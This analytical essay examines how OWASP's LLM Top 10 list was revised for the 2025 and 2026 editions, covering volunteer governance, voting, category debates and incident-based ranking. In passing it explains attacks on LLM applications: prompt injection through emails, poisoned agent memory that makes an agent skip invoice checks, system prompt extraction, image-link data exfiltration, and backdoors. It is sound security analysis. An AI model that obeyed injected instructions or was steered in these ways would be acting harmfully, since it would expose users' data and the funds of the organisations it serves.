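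In version 0.9, OWASP reported that a sub-team of at least 12 experts had examined each entry. Ten such teams would have at least 120 places, which fits the claim of over 125 contributors if few people served on more than one team.

### Who ends up doing the work

Examining an entry takes less time than writing it. Klondike recalled writing the one on insecure output handling with only a few others, and OWASP's GitHub log for the project shows a similarly small group working on the next edition. It lists 30 events between 19 and 25 May 2024, during the call for new entries, all by Dawson, Huang, Sotiropoulos and Wilson. Dawson made 18 of the 20 changes to the main copy.

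Most of these were merges, in which someone with the right permissions accepts a proposed change, and ten of the 18 brought in other people's work. Judging by the file names and descriptions, 12 candidates for the new edition entered the main copy that week: six by Dawson, three by Vaibhav Malik, and one each by Huang, Wilson and Markus Hupfauer. One of Dawson's candidates was "improper error handling", which the volunteers had rejected the year before.

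A single week is a small sample, and the volunteers may have done other work outside GitHub. But Dawson already had several roles in October 2023. He was the release lead for version 1.1 and led the work on its entries. The project's newsletter, OWASP (2023), reported that month that he was also trying to build a deliberately vulnerable application for practice and needed helpers. If he had left in May 2024, the project would have lost the leader of the new edition, its busiest editor and the author of half that week's candidates.

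Twelve of the original 15 core members had left the team by the end of 2026, and OWASP gives no reasons. Volunteer work can lead to burnout, but there is no direct evidence of it here. The members may also have changed jobs or finished what they joined to do.

All non-sensitive discussion about managing the project takes place on Slack, while sensitive matters go to a private list. OWASP promises to document and publish all major decisions, but lazy consensus, which treats silence as agreement, is meant for the many smaller ones. A volunteer who is away for four days can miss both a proposal and the 72-hour deadline for objecting to it. The rule therefore favours people who read Slack every day, who are likely to be the ones already running the project. Open project meetings every two weeks give the others another chance to speak, though possibly after the deadline.

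Volunteers also need to know whom to approach when they disagree, and OWASP's pages have not always made this clear. In July 2026, the page for the LLM Top 10 initiative named Sonu Kumar and Del Rosario as its leads. By December, the leadership page listed Lambros as a co-lead of that initiative, with Kumar on red teaming and Del Rosario on agent security. The leads may have changed around the release of the 2026 edition, or one of the pages may have been wrong. The project's top roles are also unclear, since the September announcement called Clinton "chair" and Wilson a "board member", while the leadership page listed both as co-chairs.

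The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project on AI security, distinguishes more clearly between discussion and writing. OWASP invites anyone to join the project's community channel on Slack, but people must apply to become authors, who have a separate, closed channel. This is less welcoming than a project where anyone can contribute, but newcomers know which group they are in.

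## Choosing the categories for the 2025 edition

The volunteers began the first full revision of the list on 1 February 2024, six months after version 1.0, according to the meeting summaries in OWASP's *LLM Top 10 Bi-Weekly Project Meetings*. They planned to publish on 1 October, but the new list came out seven weeks late, on 19 November. By then they were calling it the 2025 edition.

The volunteers started by surveying people about the existing list. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, the technology writer John P. Mello reported that the survey drew more than 100 responses, about three-quarters of them from people who were new to the project or had only followed it until then. Data privacy was a prominent concern. Wilson was surprised that security people also wanted advice on safety and bias, which had not been part of their job before. He told Mello that "everything is on the table" and that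 he hoped for a new version by the summer.

OWASP then published a roadmap that gave each decision its own dates.

| Step | Planned dates (2024) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on existing entries | 15–30 April | Finished before the call for new entries |
| Call for new entries | 15 May–15 June | 34 candidates |
| Vote on candidates | 16–30 June | Held on schedule |
| Merging and cutting | 15 July–1 August | Still unfinished in September |
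| Data analysis and ranking vote | 1 August–1 September | Vote on 12 finalists closed on 15 October |
| Cleaning up the entries | 1–15 September | Drafts due on 4 October, release candidate by 6 November |
| Publication | 1 October | 19 November |

The project fell behind schedule while merging entries. In its September newsletter, OWASP (2024) reported a delay of about four weeks; it still had 13 entries and was consolidating two of them. The delay also changed the order of the work, probably for the better. The roadmap had put the vote on the ranking before the cleanup of the text. In practice, drafts were due 11 days before voting closed, so voters could read nearly finished entries before they chose.

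### Thirty-four candidates

Anyone could propose a candidate by filling in a template and uploading it to the project's GitHub folder. According to OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024), there were "no limits" on what people could suggest, and substantial rewrites of existing entries were as welcome as new ideas.

In its June newsletter, OWASP sorted the 34 results into eight groups. Thirteen candidates concerned attacks on models, five concerned "cyber threats", four concerned safety and trust, and another four concerned infrastructure. Three dealt with advanced model capabilities, two with agents, two with application design, and one with instructions hidden in images, audio or video.

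There were fewer new ideas than candidates. Three candidates were labelled as rewrites of existing entries, and a fourth, "sensitive information disclosure", had the same name as an existing entry. Others nearly duplicated each other. For example, "unrestricted resource consumption" and "resource exhaustion" both covered much the same risk as the existing entry on model denial of service.

The "cyber threats" had a different problem, because they are crimes that people commit with AI. They included deepfakes, faked voices and AI-assisted social engineering, which means using AI to trick people into handing over money or information. A developer who secures a chatbot perfectly still can't stop a stranger from using another model to imitate a chief executive. None of the five became an entry.

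With so many candidates, the volunteers also questioned whether to stop at ten entries. Krishna Sankar, who edited the newsletter, asked whether the list should become a top 20 or even a top 40. OWASP's *Episode 15* (2024) mentions a top 20 in its summary of the 6 June meeting, as a way to recognise emerging vulnerabilities. But Sankar also wanted people with little time and "a low attention span" to read the list, and each extra entry makes that less likely. The volunteers kept ten entries, and OWASP (2024) described the list as "a top list, not an everything list" in the newsletter announcing the finished edition.

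The June ballot asked people whether to accept each candidate, combine it with an existing entry or ignore it. Every newsletter reader was invited to vote, which made the ballot much more open than the project's formal decisions, in which only its leaders have binding votes. OWASP (2024) reported the outcome in July. Prompt injection had very high priority, as expected. Agents and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, also did well. Leaked system prompts had also risen in importance.

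Wilson summarised the results in slides, and the project put the raw votes on GitHub. The newsletter listed the popular subjects but did not give the turnout or the margins.

### Twelve finalists for ten places

The core team did the merging on Slack and on calls. By 27 September, OWASP's wiki listed eight entries that would continue from the first edition and four "emerging candidates". Each had a named lead, who had to submit a finished draft by 5 pm Eastern time on 4 October.

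Rachel James led the entry on prompt injection, Ken Huang output handling, Aruneesh Salhotra supply chain, Andrew Smith excessive agency and Wilson overreliance. Ads Dawson led three of the continuing entries (sensitive information disclosure, data and model poisoning, and unbounded consumption) and one of the four emerging candidates, backdoor attacks, so he was responsible for a third of the finalists. Of the other emerging candidates, Sankar led the one on RAG, Aditya Rana system prompt leakage, and a "John S", presumably Sotiropoulos, insecure design.

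OWASP also told the leads to fix some "nonsensical" names. According to the wiki, an entry should name a vulnerability, so its title shouldn't contain words such as "insecure". "Insecure output handling" therefore became "improper output handling".

The final ballot listed 12 candidates, and OWASP (2024) asked readers to choose ten by 15 October, so voters were in effect deciding which two to leave out. Random choices alone would have given each candidate the support of 83% of voters on average. The newsletter did not include instructions to rank the ten. If the form recorded only the choices, an entry's vote count would reflect how few people wanted to drop it, which is a poor measure of how serious the risk is.

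Voters also received information that favored some entries over others. In September, Sankar used the newsletter to ask readers to vote for his own entry on RAG. He openly called this a "shameless plug", but the other leads had no newsletter. The October issue included an informal comparison of the old and new lists that Wilson had sent round. It described RAG, backdoor attacks and system prompt leakage as "key new entries" while people were still voting on them, and left out the fourth new candidate, insecure design.

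Backdoor attacks and insecure design were the only finalists without their own entries in the 2025 edition. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone builds into a model during training, so it fitted easily into data and model poisoning, where OWASP now mentions it. Insecure design was vaguer, since the June newsletter had defined it as the result of "insufficient knowledge about AI products", which could cover almost any mistake.

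The volunteers finalised the list at their meeting on 23 October. By 6 November they had a release candidate and, according to OWASP's *Episode 24* (2024), were collecting feedback on errors and formatting.

### The argument over leaked system prompts

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer gives the model, which users don't normally see. For example, a bank might tell its chatbot to discuss only the bank's products. Users can often persuade a model to reveal these instructions, and two of the 34 candidates dealt with this. "System prompt leakage" covered the disclosure itself, while "Bypassing system instructions using system prompt leakage" covered what an attacker does next.

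On Slack, contributors distinguished the same two problems. If a developer puts a password in the system prompt, leaking the prompt exposes the password. If the prompt contains the model's rules, an attacker who reads them may find them easier to get around. Sankar suggested that no new entry was necessary because the first edition already covered sensitive information disclosure and prompt injection. He proposed adding a passage on system prompts to each of those two entries. He also proposed adding one to the entry on output handling, with advice to filter system instructions out of the model's answers, and hoped the filter would not itself be another system instruction.

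The argument for a separate entry was more practical. When OWASP released the list, it said that the community had asked for one and that real exploits existed. Many developers had assumed that nobody could get at their prompts, and short passages in three other entries would have done little to correct such a common mistake.

System prompt leakage became the seventh entry, but its text accepts much of the argument against including it. The volunteers wrote in OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that disclosure of the prompt "does not present the real risk". One of their examples is a banking chatbot whose prompt contains a $5,000 daily transaction limit. A customer who reads the prompt gains very little if the bank's payment system enforces the limit, but if only the model enforces it, knowing the rule may help the customer get the model to allow a larger payment. Keeping the wording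 secret would not help much anyway, since OWASP expects attackers to work out many of the rules by using the chatbot.

This left the entry with a title that points to the wrong problem. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang, a security researcher who had contributed to the first edition but not the second, called the entry a decent discussion under a confusing name: "the risk isn't the prompt leaking, it's thinking it won't". The post also objected that OWASP's recommendation to enforce security controls outside the model came fourth, when rharang would have put it first.

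The objection to the title is serious for an awareness document because many people will read only the ten titles. Someone who sees "system prompt leakage" on a slide may well decide to hide the prompt more carefully, but OWASP advises writing it as though everyone could read it. The 2026 edition changed the title to "hidden context exposure", which covers more than the system prompt but still suggests that the goal is to prevent exposure.

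### Agents and excessive agency

The two candidates on agents competed with the existing entry on excessive agency. "Agent autonomy escalation" described an agent that gains more control than its developer intended, through an attack or a configuration mistake, which is nearly the same as excessive agency. "Vulnerable autonomous agents" was broader and included attackers who manipulate an agent's surroundings, tamper with its internal state or exploit flaws in its logic.

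Sotiropoulos and Fabrizio Cilli led a Slack channel on the question, and OWASP's July newsletter set out both views. Agents are autonomous by definition, so they clearly relate to excessive agency, but they also change how an application works. Older applications send a request to a model and get an answer, whereas an agent may be one of many parts in a distributed system, some running on users' devices, and a person can't easily supervise them all. The volunteers discussed the subject again at meetings on 1 August and 11 September. By the end of September OWASP had dropped both candidates, and it expanded excessive agency instead.

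That was a good solution for agents with too much power, because the remedy is to remove the functions and permissions a system doesn't need, whether or not anyone calls it an agent. It was less good for the other attacks. For example, an attacker might add a false note to the memory of an agent that pays a company's bills, to make it skip checks on one supplier's invoices. The agent could then pay a fraudulent invoice even if it had only the permissions its job requires. A lower payment limit would reduce the loss, but the developer would also have to protect the memory.

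The volunteers returned to these risks a year later in the Agentic Top 10 (OWASP, 2025), which has separate categories for poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents.

Contributors also had trouble telling excessive agency from improper output handling, since a model can do damage in either case. Wilson used HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to explain the difference. Letting HAL run the ship's life support is excessive agency, because someone chose to do so deliberately. Tricking a model into generating malicious code belongs under improper output handling.

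### Dropping the plugin entry

Insecure plugin design disappeared from the list with much less discussion. The September wiki page has "DEPRECATE" in place of the name of the entry's lead, followed by "John S" in brackets, and gives no reason. The eight continuing entries and four emerging candidates make up all 12 finalists, so the core team seems to have removed the plugin entry before the October vote. Voters may not have noticed, because Wilson's comparison in the October newsletter said the new list "reemphasized" insecure plugin design and gave more guidance on it.

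The decision to drop the plugin entry is easy to defend, because other entries can cover the same risks. Pillar Security's *Strengthening LLM Security* notes that the excessive agency entry now covers aspects of the old one. Plugins that accept unchecked text fit under improper output handling, since a plugin is a program that receives the model's output.

The word "plugin" had also tied the category to the ChatGPT feature that put it on the list in 2023. A year later, one of the 34 candidates described similar risks as "function calling", and OWASP's release for the new edition referred to "extensions". A category that describes the mistake is less likely to become dated when the terms change. Still, the old entry had advice specifically for people who write plugins for other people's models, and they now have to find it in entries written mainly for application developers.

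### The call for data

While collecting candidates, the volunteers also tried to collect evidence. In *Call for Data!*, Emmanuel Guilherme Junior (2024) invited companies, researchers and security professionals to submit datasets between 20 May and 30 June. Contributors could send a spreadsheet or a JSON file, a common format for structured data, and had to follow a template so that the team could combine the results. He planned to analyse the data in July, but in that month's newsletter the team was still asking for contributions, which it said would "form the basis for v2".

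When OWASP announced the finished 2025 list, Wilson credited brainstorming sessions, voting and feedback from professionals. The announcement didn't mention any data submitted by organisations. Two years later, Wilson told ReversingLabs that the 2026 edition was the first with enough data to significantly influence the decision, so any data submitted in 2024 was evidently too little to rank the ten risks.

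Wilson had anticipated part of the difficulty. He told Mello that the public records of known software vulnerabilities, which other OWASP lists draw on, were a poor fit for language models. An application is either open to SQL injection or not, but every language model takes in untrusted text, so the question is how vulnerable it is, and to what. The project was working with MITRE and others on a standard way to record such cases.

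The timing can't have helped either, because the call for data closed on the same day as the vote on the candidates, months before the volunteers had settled the categories. A company with 50 cases of leaked system prompts could not have known whether the volunteers would classify them as a separate risk, as disclosures of sensitive information or as prompt injections. The volunteers had faced the same problem in 2023.

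The ranking therefore still depended on judgement, though practitioners had more experience by then. Wilson gave his reasons in Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. Sensitive information disclosure rose from sixth to second because models or compromised systems had repeatedly exposed private data. Supply chain risks had been mostly theoretical in 2023, but people had since found poisoned models and tainted datasets, and Wilson now called the AI supply chain "a dumpster fire of epic proportions". That category rose from fifth to third, as Gavin Klondike had predicted when the first version came out.

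### From the 2023 list to the 2025 list

The table shows what happened to each entry, with its rank in brackets. HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025* includes a similar comparison but labels the 2023 entries "2024".

| 2023 edition | 2025 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (1) | Prompt injection (1) | Kept |
| Insecure output handling (2) | Improper output handling (5) | Renamed |
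| Training data poisoning (3) | Data and model poisoning (4) | Renamed and widened |
| Model denial of service (4) | Unbounded consumption (10) | Renamed and widened to include unexpected costs |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities (5) | Supply chain (3) | Kept |
| Sensitive information disclosure (6) | Sensitive information disclosure (2) | Kept |
| Insecure plugin design (7) | – | Gone, with parts now under excessive agency |
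| Excessive agency (8) | Excessive agency (6) | Kept and expanded to cover agents |
| Overreliance (9) | Misinformation (9) | Replaced, with some of the same content |
| Model theft (10) | – | Merged into unbounded consumption |
| – | System prompt leakage (7) | New |
| – | Vector and embedding weaknesses (8) | New |

### Causes, consequences and overlaps

Anyone who draws up a list of security risks has to decide whether to name the mistakes or the damage they cause. The team behind OWASP's web list prefers to name the mistakes, but the 2025 edition of the LLM list mixes the two. "Improper output handling" is a developer's mistake, while "sensitive information disclosure" is damage that may result from several different mistakes.

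The 2025 edition replaced the overreliance entry with one on misinformation. The person who proposed the rewrite pointed out that trusting a model too much doesn't cause it to produce false statements, and argued that those statements deserved their own entry. The causal point is true, but developers can do more about overreliance than about false statements, for instance by requiring someone to check an answer before anybody acts on it. The new name also didn't settle the old question of whether the entry belongs on a security list, and rharang thought that strictly speaking it did not.

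The name "Excessive Agency" could have been more specific about the cause. The same post suggested "Failure to Implement Least Privilege", after the principle that a program should have only the access it needs. An experienced security engineer would immediately know how to fix a problem with that name, but a manager who has never heard of least privilege would probably learn more from the existing one.

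Merging entries is convenient, but the resulting title may not fit everything under it. Unbounded consumption means letting people send a model as many requests as they like. This can slow the service down, run up costs or let someone collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, so it made some sense to move model theft there. But the 2023 entry on model theft also covered people who steal the model's files, and limiting requests doesn't stop them. rharang noticed that many of the recommended measures deal with the attacks that unlimited use makes possible and have little to do with limiting use.

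The new entry on vectors and embeddings shows how hard it is to decide how broad a category should be. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the meaning of a piece of text. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems commonly use embeddings to find the documents closest in meaning to a user's question. Sankar's candidate was first called "model augmentation", then "retrieval-augmented generation", and he expected it to grow one day into "model adaptation". The published title refers to the underlying technique, which fewer readers will recognise.

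The list could also do without the entry. In rharang's view, hidden instructions in a retrieved document are prompt injection, and the other risks could go under excessive agency and supply chain. Wilson, however, considered the entry the biggest development in the new list, because some form of RAG had become the default design for companies' LLM applications. I'd give more weight to readers who are building such systems than to the tidiness of the list.

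A developer building one can find most of the relevant advice in a single place, but the list repeats some material, and the category may become outdated, as the plugin entry did.

Wilson has never minded repetition in the list. He wrote during the revision that the document should get people thinking about the risks, and that he did not see it as a "mutually exclusive taxonomy". Contributors disagreed about how prompt injection, the first entry, relates to jailbreaking, and were still discussing a new definition on 9 October, six days before voting closed. Heather Lin, a contributor, suggested that prompt injection breaks out of the limits set by the application, while jailbreaking gets past the safeguards in the model. She thought that in most cases an attacker needs prompt injection to achieve jailbreaking.

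Overlap between entries does more harm when it hides a gap. The data poisoning and supply chain entries both cover tampered training data, and rharang found the difference between them unclear. Yet the poisoning entry left out the measure rharang considered most important, which is controlling who can change the training data. Cleaning the data achieves little if an attacker can contaminate it again.

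Separate entries can also contradict each other. Under sensitive information disclosure, OWASP advised developers to hide the system prompt, but under system prompt leakage it told them not to treat the prompt as a secret. Different volunteers had led the two drafts. A developer who read only one entry might have followed the wrong advice.

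## Ranking the 2026 edition by votes and incident records

The 2024 call for data had brought in too little evidence to rank ten risks, so for the third edition the volunteers turned to public records. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that they gathered 7,714 incident reports from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. They then built classifiers, programs that assigned each report to a risk category. The classifiers sorted 6,639 of the reports, and the other 1,075, about one in seven, had too little detail to classify.

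Practitioners voted as before, and their vote made up three-quarters of the final ranking. The incident record made up the other quarter.

OWASP (2026) dated the new edition 3 August on its download page, but its main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August. The OWASP GenAI Security Project still counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition in the first 48 hours. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the document grew from 46 pages to 122. Few people will read all of it, so many will know the edition only by its ten titles and their order.

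### What counts as an incident

A vulnerability database lists flaws in products, including flaws nobody has exploited. An entry might record that one version of a software library lets an attacker run code. A database of harms lists events, such as a chatbot's false answer that cost somebody money. The 7,714 "incidents" therefore include both actual harms and flaws that may never have caused harm.

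The ranking depends partly on how many reports come from each source. False answers seldom appear in a vulnerability database, because they aren't a flaw in one version of a product that the vendor can fix. If the volunteers had taken more of their reports from the harm database, misinformation would probably have ranked higher.

The incident record also can't show what share of applications have a weakness, which the web Top 10's test data can. Incident databases record only failures, and nobody knows how many LLM applications ran all year without trouble. A simple count treats a minor flaw the same as a disastrous breach, and none of the main descriptions of the 2026 method mentions a severity correction like the web list's.

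OWASP's download page doesn't explain the ranking method. The fullest descriptions come from ReversingLabs, Respan and Invicti, a security testing company whose article *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the document at length. These descriptions leave out several details needed to repeat the ranking.

| Part of the method | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms | Their names, and how many reports came from each |
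| Period | About one year | Start and end dates |
| Classification | Software sorted 6,639 of 7,714 reports | Its error rate, and whether one report could count towards several categories |
| Vote | "Hundreds" of practitioners | The exact number of voters, the form of the ballot and the result for each entry |
| Formula | Three-quarters vote, one-quarter incidents | How the team put votes and incidents on the same scale |

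OWASP's page for the LLM Top 10 initiative has no vote totals, dataset or formula either.

### Why the formula matters

The ranking gives votes three-quarters of the weight and incidents one-quarter, but these weights alone don't determine the order. Votes and incidents are in different units, so the team had to convert them to a common scale first, and two simple ways of doing so can put different risks first. The following example uses invented numbers.

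Suppose practitioners vote entry A first, but it comes 12th by number of incidents. Entry B comes third on both. One method is to average the places:

- Entry A: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75
- Entry B: 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.0

A lower result is better, so B ranks above A.

The other method is to give each entry a score between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.00 in the vote and 0.05 on incidents, while B scores 0.80 and 0.60:

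- Entry A: 0.75 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.7625
- Entry B: 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75

A higher score is better, so A now ranks just above B, with the same weights as before.

Averaging ranks ignores how far apart the entries are. Averaging scores keeps that information, but somebody has to choose the scale. If the most common category has 2,000 incidents and another has 200, the second could score 0.10 as a plain proportion or about 0.70 on a logarithmic scale, which compresses large differences. The scale could affect the order as much as the weights do.

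The final order suggests that OWASP did not average each category's places in the vote and the incident record. Prompt injection finished first, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. The volunteers must therefore have compared at least 11 categories, and prompt injection's average could have been no better than 3.5, for first place in the vote and 11th by incidents. Sensitive information disclosure finished second overall, with similar results in the vote and the incident record. If it had come second on both, it would have finished first with an average of 2.0.

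Averaging each entry's ranks in the vote and the incident records could still have produced the published order if sensitive information disclosure had ranked fourth in both and the entries above it in the vote had ranked low on incidents. That seems unlikely, so OWASP probably used some kind of score.

### The new order

All ten subjects from the 2025 edition are still on the list, but only the first two kept their places.

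| 2026 place | Entry | 2025 place | Notable in the 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Adds instructions hidden in images and audio |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Covers leaks through logs, tool calls and response times as well as answers |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Little new material |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Adds model files that turn out not to be what their labels claim |
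| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Adds further training that removes a model's safety behaviour |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Emphasises requests that cost the attacker little and the victim a lot |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Covers false output that other software acts on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | Adds tool descriptions, retrieved policies and other hidden material |
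| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Same scope, according to Invicti |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Adds command-line terminals and programs that fetch links automatically |

The volunteers put new risks into existing entries instead of creating categories for them. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain. This keeps the list at ten but makes comparisons with 2025 harder, because a wider entry can get more votes and cover more incidents even if the original risk hasn't grown.

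Improper output handling is the clearest exception, because it fell five places while its scope widened. The entry now includes characters that can change what a terminal displays or does, and chat windows that automatically load an outside image named in the model's answer. An attacker can use the image's address to send out stolen data. Advait Patel, who created the OWASP tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped because everything above it had become more urgent, "not because output handling got safe".

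Hidden context exposure is the only entry with a new name. It covers everything an application gives the model that the user isn't meant to see, such as descriptions of the tools the model can use or policy documents the application has looked up. For example, if a shop's chatbot reveals that it has a tool for issuing refunds, an attacker can target that tool. Invicti reports that OWASP treats exposure mainly as making other attacks worse and rates its severity from informational to critical. OWASP's advice is much the same as it was for system prompts. According to an SC Media article produced with the project, developers should keep no secrets in hidden context and should not rely on it alone to enforce permissions.

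Unbounded consumption climbed the most, from tenth to sixth, though Invicti says excessive agency did. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, as the agent calls the model again, runs code, queries other services and retries whatever failed. Limiting the number of chat messages does little to prevent this, so developers also need limits on spending and on the number of steps an agent can take.

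It isn't clear whether the vote or the incidents moved this entry. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* credits the practitioners' vote, while Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* credits incident data with raising the entry above where consensus alone would have put it. Both companies are software vendors summarising the same document. A table of each entry's vote and incident scores would show which account is right.

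### Excessive agency in third place

The rise of excessive agency has better support, since the entry did well in both the vote and the incident record, so the evidence for it doesn't depend much on how OWASP weighted the two. In the project's press release, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, called it the risk on which expert judgement and the record "agree most clearly". Invicti repeats his claim, but also says sensitive information disclosure is the only entry where the vote and incidents fully agree.

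A change in how companies use models probably explains much of the rise. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications used to be simple chat interfaces or tools that performed a single step. By 2026, agents that had memory, could access files and could carry out long tasks had become normal. NTTデータ先端技術, a Japanese company in the NTT Data group, published a column titled *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026). It observes that OWASP added little to the entry's text and concludes that long-standing concerns had surfaced in practice. A wider definition is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, although the new method may have contributed.

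Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He argued in ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency — pointed at the right thing." In his view, an AI system needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security flaws, and restricting it for safety's sake would make an organisation's system less capable and less secure.

Maccherone makes a good case against limiting agents for the sake of it, but OWASP's entry is about functions, permissions and autonomy beyond what the job requires. An agent that repairs code needs to change code but doesn't need access to the customer database, and removing that access wouldn't make it worse at repairs. His argument is also about the remedy, which has little bearing on how often excessive agency causes incidents.

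He is more persuasive about how companies may respond. He accepts OWASP's advice to contain the damage in principle, but expects security teams to add one approval step after another. Traditional software stays the same between releases, so someone can review it before it runs. An agent works out what to do each time it runs, so nobody can approve its sequence of actions in advance. He prefers systems that notice failures quickly, find the cause and adapt.

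Some actions can't wait for that feedback, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending money to a thief. In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, Constantin (2026) summarises Wilson's advice to reserve human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Wilson's other measures work without human supervision: read-only tools, requests made with the user's own limited permissions, and a separate check between the model and other systems. None of these requires predicting exactly what the agent will do. A company could use them and still build the monitoring that Maccherone wants.

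### Why misinformation did better on incidents than in the vote

Misinformation had the widest gap between its rank by votes and its rank by incidents. Practitioners put it near the bottom, but it came near the top by number of incidents, and it finished seventh. Respan writes that the incidents pulled it up several places. That is measured from where the new vote alone would have put it, so it is compatible with a rise of only two places since 2025.

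OWASP attributes this to practitioners underestimating how far the effects of a wrong answer can spread. Software now uses a model's output to make decisions, write code and operate other tools. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a serious flaw and files an urgent report. An engineer could then spend three hours looking for it. If the assistant could also change the live system, the same mistake might do much more damage.

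Mend.io suggests that security people look for attackers, and these failures often have none. A high incident count doesn't show what each case cost, so the record doesn't support Mend.io's further claim that these failures are the most expensive.

Voters may also have ranked misinformation low because they doubted it belonged on a security list. Critics had raised that doubt about overreliance, this entry's predecessor, since 2023. Someone who thinks false answers are common but are the quality team's responsibility could reasonably put misinformation last on a ballot about security. The gap would then reflect a dispute over the list's scope and wouldn't prove that practitioners had misjudged the danger. OWASP could find out by asking voters separately how often each risk causes harm and whether it belongs on the list.

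### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

Prompt injection has the opposite gap, which OWASP's document attributes to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the document's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

Dave Hayes of FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of a whole database, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". The attack still fools the model, but the company has nothing to report, and no public incident database will include the case.

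However, Wilson told the same publication that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June 2026. If nobody can reliably stop injections, the low count must come mostly from limiting the damage. But excessive agency ranked high in the incident record, which suggests that many companies haven't limited what their AI systems can do. Invicti attributes the low count to working defences, yet describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as "mostly undefended".

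To test its explanation, OWASP would need to know how many attacks people attempt. Several companies could share how many injections they detected, how many got past the model and how many caused harm. Many attempts and few harmful successes would support the explanation. Running the same attacks on well-protected and poorly protected applications would show how much of the difference comes from the defences.

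The same figures would also test whether harmful prompt injection is rarer than practitioners think. They may overestimate it because security companies talk about it constantly and because it has been first in every edition of the list, from which many voters probably learned about AI security. Finding few attempts, even against poorly protected applications, would suggest that prompt injection is less of a danger than its reputation implies.

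#### Reports that never reach a database

A company that discovers a prompt injection flaw in its own chatbot can often fix it on its own servers without telling anyone, because customers have no update to install and so don't need a public notice. Other flaws in online services can also go unreported for this reason, and under-reporting lowers prompt injection's rank only if it affects that category more than the rest.

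Under-reporting may well explain part of the gap between the votes and the incident records. A successful injection can look like an ordinary conversation, and the company may never notice it. A leak of customer records is harder to miss, and the company may have a legal duty to disclose it. Confidential reports from companies or their insurers would help test this explanation. If private files contained ten injections for each public one, but only two data leaks for each public one, under-reporting would account for part of the gap.

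Vulnerability databases are also incomplete. Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, criticised a news story claiming that SQL injection had surged to its highest level in three years. The story used data from CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. CVE isn't guaranteed to include every disclosed flaw, so its count can change because its coverage has changed.

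Wilson pointed out during work on the 2025 edition that such databases suit language models poorly. OWASP could check the effect without collecting new data by publishing the counts for each database and recalculating the ranking with one database left out at a time.

#### One attack, several categories

Classification could produce the same gap. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, and an assistant follows them and sends out a confidential file. This is prompt injection, but it is also sensitive information disclosure and probably excessive agency. If the classifier can assign only one category and assigns the one that describes the result, the incident isn't counted under prompt injection, even though prompt injection caused it.

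A diagram in OWASP's document arranges the ten entries in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, risks that make an attack worse in the middle and final effects at the centre. A single attack can pass through all three. Excessive agency is in the middle ring, but it can also be a way in if an agent uses a tool that an attacker has already compromised.

This explanation would account for both large gaps. A victim usually notices an effect first, such as a false answer or a leaked file, and may never learn what caused it. Reports would then record misinformation and sensitive information disclosure more often than prompt injection. The 1,075 reports that the team left out for lack of detail could include many such cases. But a researcher who discovers a prompt injection will normally call it one, so software can recognise the category fairly easily.

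People can classify a small number of cases more carefully. Claw Times reports that OWASP's round-up for early 2026 described eight incidents and matched each to both the LLM list and the Agentic Top 10. Even these can be hard to classify. In one case, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to help break into Mexican government agencies. That is a crime committed with a model, much like the "cyber threats" the volunteers left off the 2025 list, and it is weak evidence of whether LLM applications are secure.

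Classifier error is the easiest explanation to check. Two people could independently read a random sample of perhaps 300 reports, including some that the software couldn't sort, and record both the cause and the effect of each. Comparing their answers with the classifier's would show how often it was wrong and in which direction. Until OWASP publishes a check like this, the defence effect is a plausible guess, and the low count doesn't show that defences work.

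OWASP's explanation of the two gaps is also a little convenient. It treats a high count as a warning about misinformation and a low count as a sign of effective defence against prompt injection, so either result becomes a reason to worry more. But prompt injection ranked first because of the vote, which had three-quarters of the weight, and not because of this explanation.

### The case for counting incidents at a quarter

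The project leaders kept the weight of incident data low because the list is a consensus product, and one unusual year of incidents could wrongly override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry by "a tier" when perception and evidence differ widely, but too little for imperfect data to change the whole list.

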